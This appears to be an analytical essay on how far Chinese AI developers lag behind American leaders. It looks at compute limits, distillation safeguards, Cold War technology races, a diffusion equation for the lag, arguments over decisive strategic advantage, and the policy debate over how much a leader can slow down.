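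Moonshot depends more on foreign chips. It rents its computing power for training and prefers foreign providers, according to a person familiar with its operations. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months since Kimi K2. The same person said the company expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing, and estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. Another source said Moonshot was looking to rent more chips in Europe.

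Longer intervals would increase the lag even if K4 were as close to the frontier at release as K3 was, because the leaders keep improving while Moonshot trains. But the 12 months depend on Moonshot losing all access, and it may get licences or find other chips. It may also face a shortage sooner than the rule requires. Reuters cites a report by The Information that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

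These accounts come from a few unnamed people, and neither company had responded to Reuters. We can't tell what the sources had seen or whether they wanted to blame American policy for ordinary problems. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg found that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. This is more direct evidence that Chinese companies are renting fewer chips there, but it doesn't show that their models will be later or worse.

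The effect of safeguards against distillation is also hard to judge. Anthropic says they have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to Hindustan Times. But 1% of the roughly 190 million exchanges it reported in September would still be 1.9 million, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. The loss to followers could be large because exchanges without the raw reasoning are less useful, but what they learn need not fall by as much as the data does. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the safeguards, ChinaTalk reports.

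Comparing companies could help separate the two causes. If chips are the main problem, Moonshot should fall behind more than developers with enough computing power inside China. If blocked distillation is the main problem, companies that relied on American models should slow down wherever their chips are. DeepSeek would be a useful comparison because it is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. But Singh cites a former OpenAI researcher's claim that DeepSeek developed its latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it may depend on American hardware nearly as much as Moonshot does.

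## Forecasting the lag

The lag has stayed near half a year since early 2025, so the simplest forecast is that it will stay there. A regulator planning for 2028 would want a better forecast, because a new training method, a chip shortage or AI systems that do their own research could change the lag. Past technology races are one possible source of evidence.

### Six Cold War races

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important and estimated how far the slower country lagged in each.

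| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
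| Missile with several independent warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The 36 months for the fusion bomb don't fit the dates beside them, and presumably run to a later and more advanced Soviet bomb.

The six lags average 26 months, but three are four months or less and three are three years or more. In the short races, the follower had nearly finished when the leader succeeded, since no country can start a space programme and put a person into space within a month. Similarly, DeepMind had begun Gopher before OpenAI published GPT-3. A forecaster therefore needs to know what followers already have under way.

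The choice of follower makes an even bigger difference. The United States sent a person into space a month after the Soviet Union, but China, the third country to do so, took another 42 years. Britain tested a fission bomb in 1952, China in 1964 and North Korea in 2006.

Bostrom notes that the slower side often gained from espionage and published information, and that news of a success can encourage others to try. AI followers have some of the same help. But bomb makers also had to overcome physical obstacles. The philosopher Ord (2022) listed the steps to an atomic bomb, such as building a reactor and separating the plutonium, and graded them from easy, meaning almost any major power could have completed the step in less than a year, to extreme, meaning it took many years of worldwide science or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. An AI follower can buy or rent most of its equipment,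 unless a government prevents it, and can usually study the leader's product as a paying customer.

Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer match, because they need no new factories. One of his examples is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Academics discovered its two main methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. The British sold no product, so outsiders had nothing to copy and didn't know anyone was ahead of them.

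In the technology races Bostrom lists, followers lagged by one month to five years. That range is too wide to improve on forecasts based on the AI lags that researchers have measured directly.

### Small advances or large insights

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how AI will advance. Hanson expects many small advances that leak from one team to another, which would keep leads short. Yudkowsky expects a few large insights to matter most, so a team that had one to itself could pull far ahead.

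Suppose a system is the product of 1,000 small improvements, and only the leader knows 50 of them. A follower that copies the other 950 will build something nearly as good. If the system instead depends on four large insights and only the leader has the fourth, the follower may not be able to build anything comparable.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argues against expecting long leads in a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7* by KatjaGrace (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book. He writes that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, so larger groups overtake it. It also tends to sell its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but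 unlikely. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about 50 times the budget he imagined, which would lower the factor to around 200.

Reasoning models look like one of Yudkowsky's large insights, since they raised scores abruptly and started a new era of development. Yet several followers had their own within months, as Hanson would expect. The idea was large but easy to state, and OpenAI had stated it when it announced o1. The lag therefore depends on both the size of the advance and whether rivals can work out the idea from what the leader shows them.

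Hanson's view fits the record since 2020 better, but Yudkowsky's view is about a rare event. If a large and well-hidden insight appears once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in five years is about 60%.

### An equation for diffusion

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a more precise way to forecast. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader:

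follower's progress per month = own research + d × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

Here d is the fraction of the capability gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. In Gan's full model, a developer's own research speeds up as compute grows and AI systems improve. If the speeds are constant, the lag follows from simple algebra.

Let r be the leader's speed, s the speed of the follower's own research, and G the gap between them. Each month the leader adds r to the gap, the follower's research removes s, and copying removes dG. The gap settles where these balance, at

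G = (r − s) ÷ d.

The leader covers that distance in G ÷ r months, so

lag = (1 − s/r) ÷ d.

If the follower's own research is half as fast as the leader's progress and d is 0.1, the lag is five months. Halving d to 0.05 doubles the lag to ten months. If d stays at 0.1 but the leader doubles its speed while the follower's research speed stays the same, s/r falls to a quarter and the lag rises from five months to 7.5.

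The lag takes time to settle at its new value. A year after diffusion halves, the lag would have risen from five months to only about 7.3 months. If American companies' safeguards against distillation work, the lag should grow at first by a month every five or six months, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error.

The formula also implies that the lag never exceeds 1/d months, or ten months when d is 0.1, however fast the leader moves, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy and so learns faster. But Bostrom points out that a follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances or have the equipment to use them. In that case d shrinks as the gap widens, and the lag has no such limit.

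Nobody has measured d. Gan gets 10.6% a month by fitting the model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in 2025. The group assumes that the leader is four to eight months ahead and would stay ahead for about 12 months if it stopped completely. Those assumptions imply that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four months, and 58% if it is eight. The model is therefore better for comparing policies than for predicting the lag in a particular year.

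### When research speeds up

A short lead could become more valuable if AI speeds up research. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. It argues that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, a single warship of a new type could sometimes have defeated every older fleet combined. If progress were 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and at 100 times, a lead of about four months would be enough.

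Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that one project would gain such an advantage in this future. He thought a project could keep its lead because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments, so spying and leaks would not speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the US bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

He later withdrew an important step in his argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader is 90 ideas ahead and its rival gains 30 ideas a year, the lead is three years. If the rival speeds up to 300 ideas a year, the same 90-idea lead shrinks to less than four months.

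Kokotajlo compared a leader and a follower to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind also pushes both cars forward equally, the time between them shrinks. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. Kokotajlo still believed a short lead could be decisive in a fast-moving world, but he no longer thought a project could easily keep one.

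The diffusion formula gives the same results. In the table below, d is always 0.1, and the unit of capability is one month of the leader's progress at the start.

| Change | Leader's speed | Follower's own speed | Lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 5 months | 5 |
| Both companies' research doubles in speed | 2 | 1 | 5 months | 10 |
| Only the leader speeds up | 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 months | 15 |
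| Public discoveries add 1 to both speeds | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 months | 5 |

If both companies' research doubles in speed, a constant lag of five months means twice the capability gap. The effect is more extreme in Gan's scenario, in which AI systems take 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. They make about half of that progress in the last three months and, by the same equations, only about 4% of it in the first three. A forecast that gives only the lag would not show that a follower three months behind would be slightly weaker than the leader early on and vastly weaker at the end.

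The applicable row of the table depends on who can use AI for research. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that frontier companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research, so the capability gap could widen even if the ratio of compute stayed fixed. In April 2026 he thought this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Open-weight models counteract this advantage by letting every developer automate some of its research.

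### Models that leaders hold back

Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point and keep their research to themselves while investors or governments paid for it. He noted that DeepMind had never made a profit and depended on its parent company. Christiano's argument suggests that companies would be strongly tempted to sell. So far, they have done some of both. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected firms, but it announced what the model could do and later sold its Fable model to the public.

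The diffusion formula shows what holding models back could do to the lag. Suppose the leader uses each new model internally for h months before releasing it, and followers can learn only from released models. The lag becomes

lag = (1 − s/r) ÷ d + h.

If h is three months, the true lag in the original example rises from five months to eight. But anyone who compares release dates will still measure five months, because the leader's models are already three months old when released. The true lag can therefore grow while the lag measured from release dates stays the same.

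In practice, the increase would probably be less than h, because followers learn something about a model before its release from staff moves, gossip and announcements. A leader would gain the most by hiding even the fact that it was ahead, as the British cryptographers did.

### How far a leader can slow down

The size of the lead became a political question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that American companies should slow down, but that their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, limits how much they can. If they slow down by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects that don't slow down "will pull ahead", so he wanted to keep the lead as large as possible.

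On a visit to Washington, Qian heard from several people that stricter controls on China would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse for not regulating.

She also argues that people overrate China's advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. She does not think China has a useful advantage in data either. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. She thinks the consistent American lead in tests should count for more than fears about China's advantages.

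Gan's model helps with Qian's question. It suggests that Amodei's limit is too strict if the follower depends heavily on the leader, because when the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy and slows down too. In the example with a five-month lag, a leader that stopped completely would stay ahead for 6.9 months. A leader that ran at half speed for a year would give up six months of progress, more than its whole lead, but would still be about one and a half months of progress ahead.

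Amodei is right, however, if the follower advances at the leader's speed through its own research alone. A leader five months ahead could then stop for at most five months before losing its lead, or continue at half speed for ten. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of China's progress depends on American companies, and there are no reliable estimates of that share. In Gan's scenario, a leader that stops when it is six months ahead keeps its lead for 12 months if 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, and for six months if none does.

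Policies to widen the lead have modest effects in the same model. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends the lead from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion extends it to 14.9. This supports part of Qian's complaint, because someone who thinks a year is too short a margin for slowing down is unlikely to be satisfied with 15 months.

Even if both countries paused research under an agreement, the margin would shrink if they kept adding chips, because a country that secretly resumed research would have more compute. In Gan's scenario, the capability gap stays the same during the pause, but the follower needs 12 months to catch the frozen leader if it breaks the agreement at once, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two.

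### Forecasts with dates

Few people have published forecasts of the lag that can be checked on a particular date. The table lists one such forecast, an extrapolation whose date has passed, and two predicted release dates that would affect the lag.

| Forecast | Source | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models draw level with closed ones on the Intelligence Index | Dborin's extrapolation, 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
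| Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 in the first quarter of 2027 or later | Unnamed source, November 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Moonshot releases Kimi K4 around mid-2027 if it loses its foreign computing | Unnamed source, November 2026 | Mid-2027 |
| The gap between the US and China doesn't narrow much | Ho for Epoch AI, April 2026 | April 2028 to April 2029 |

Dborin's trend line failed, as his own check against other benchmarks had suggested it might. It failed more because extrapolating from one index is unreliable than because his judgement was poor.

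Ho expects the gap to narrow little over two to three years because export controls limit China's supply of chips and Chinese factories will struggle to increase production quickly. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. He also quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai, who said that the gap may be widening. Ho is less certain about later years, when China may make more of its own chips, and he notes that smuggled or rented chips could help China sooner. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips makes renting harder, so his forecast looks somewhat more likely to be right now than when he made it.

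Ho's forecast is harder to judge because he did not say how much narrowing counts as "much". Epoch AI's strict average lag for open-weight models in early 2026, six months, is a reasonable baseline, since the best of them were nearly all Chinese. If the same measure gave less than three months for the best Chinese models in April 2028, Ho would have been wrong. A lag of six months would be consistent with his forecast, but if research had sped up by then, China could be much further behind in capability than it was in 2026.
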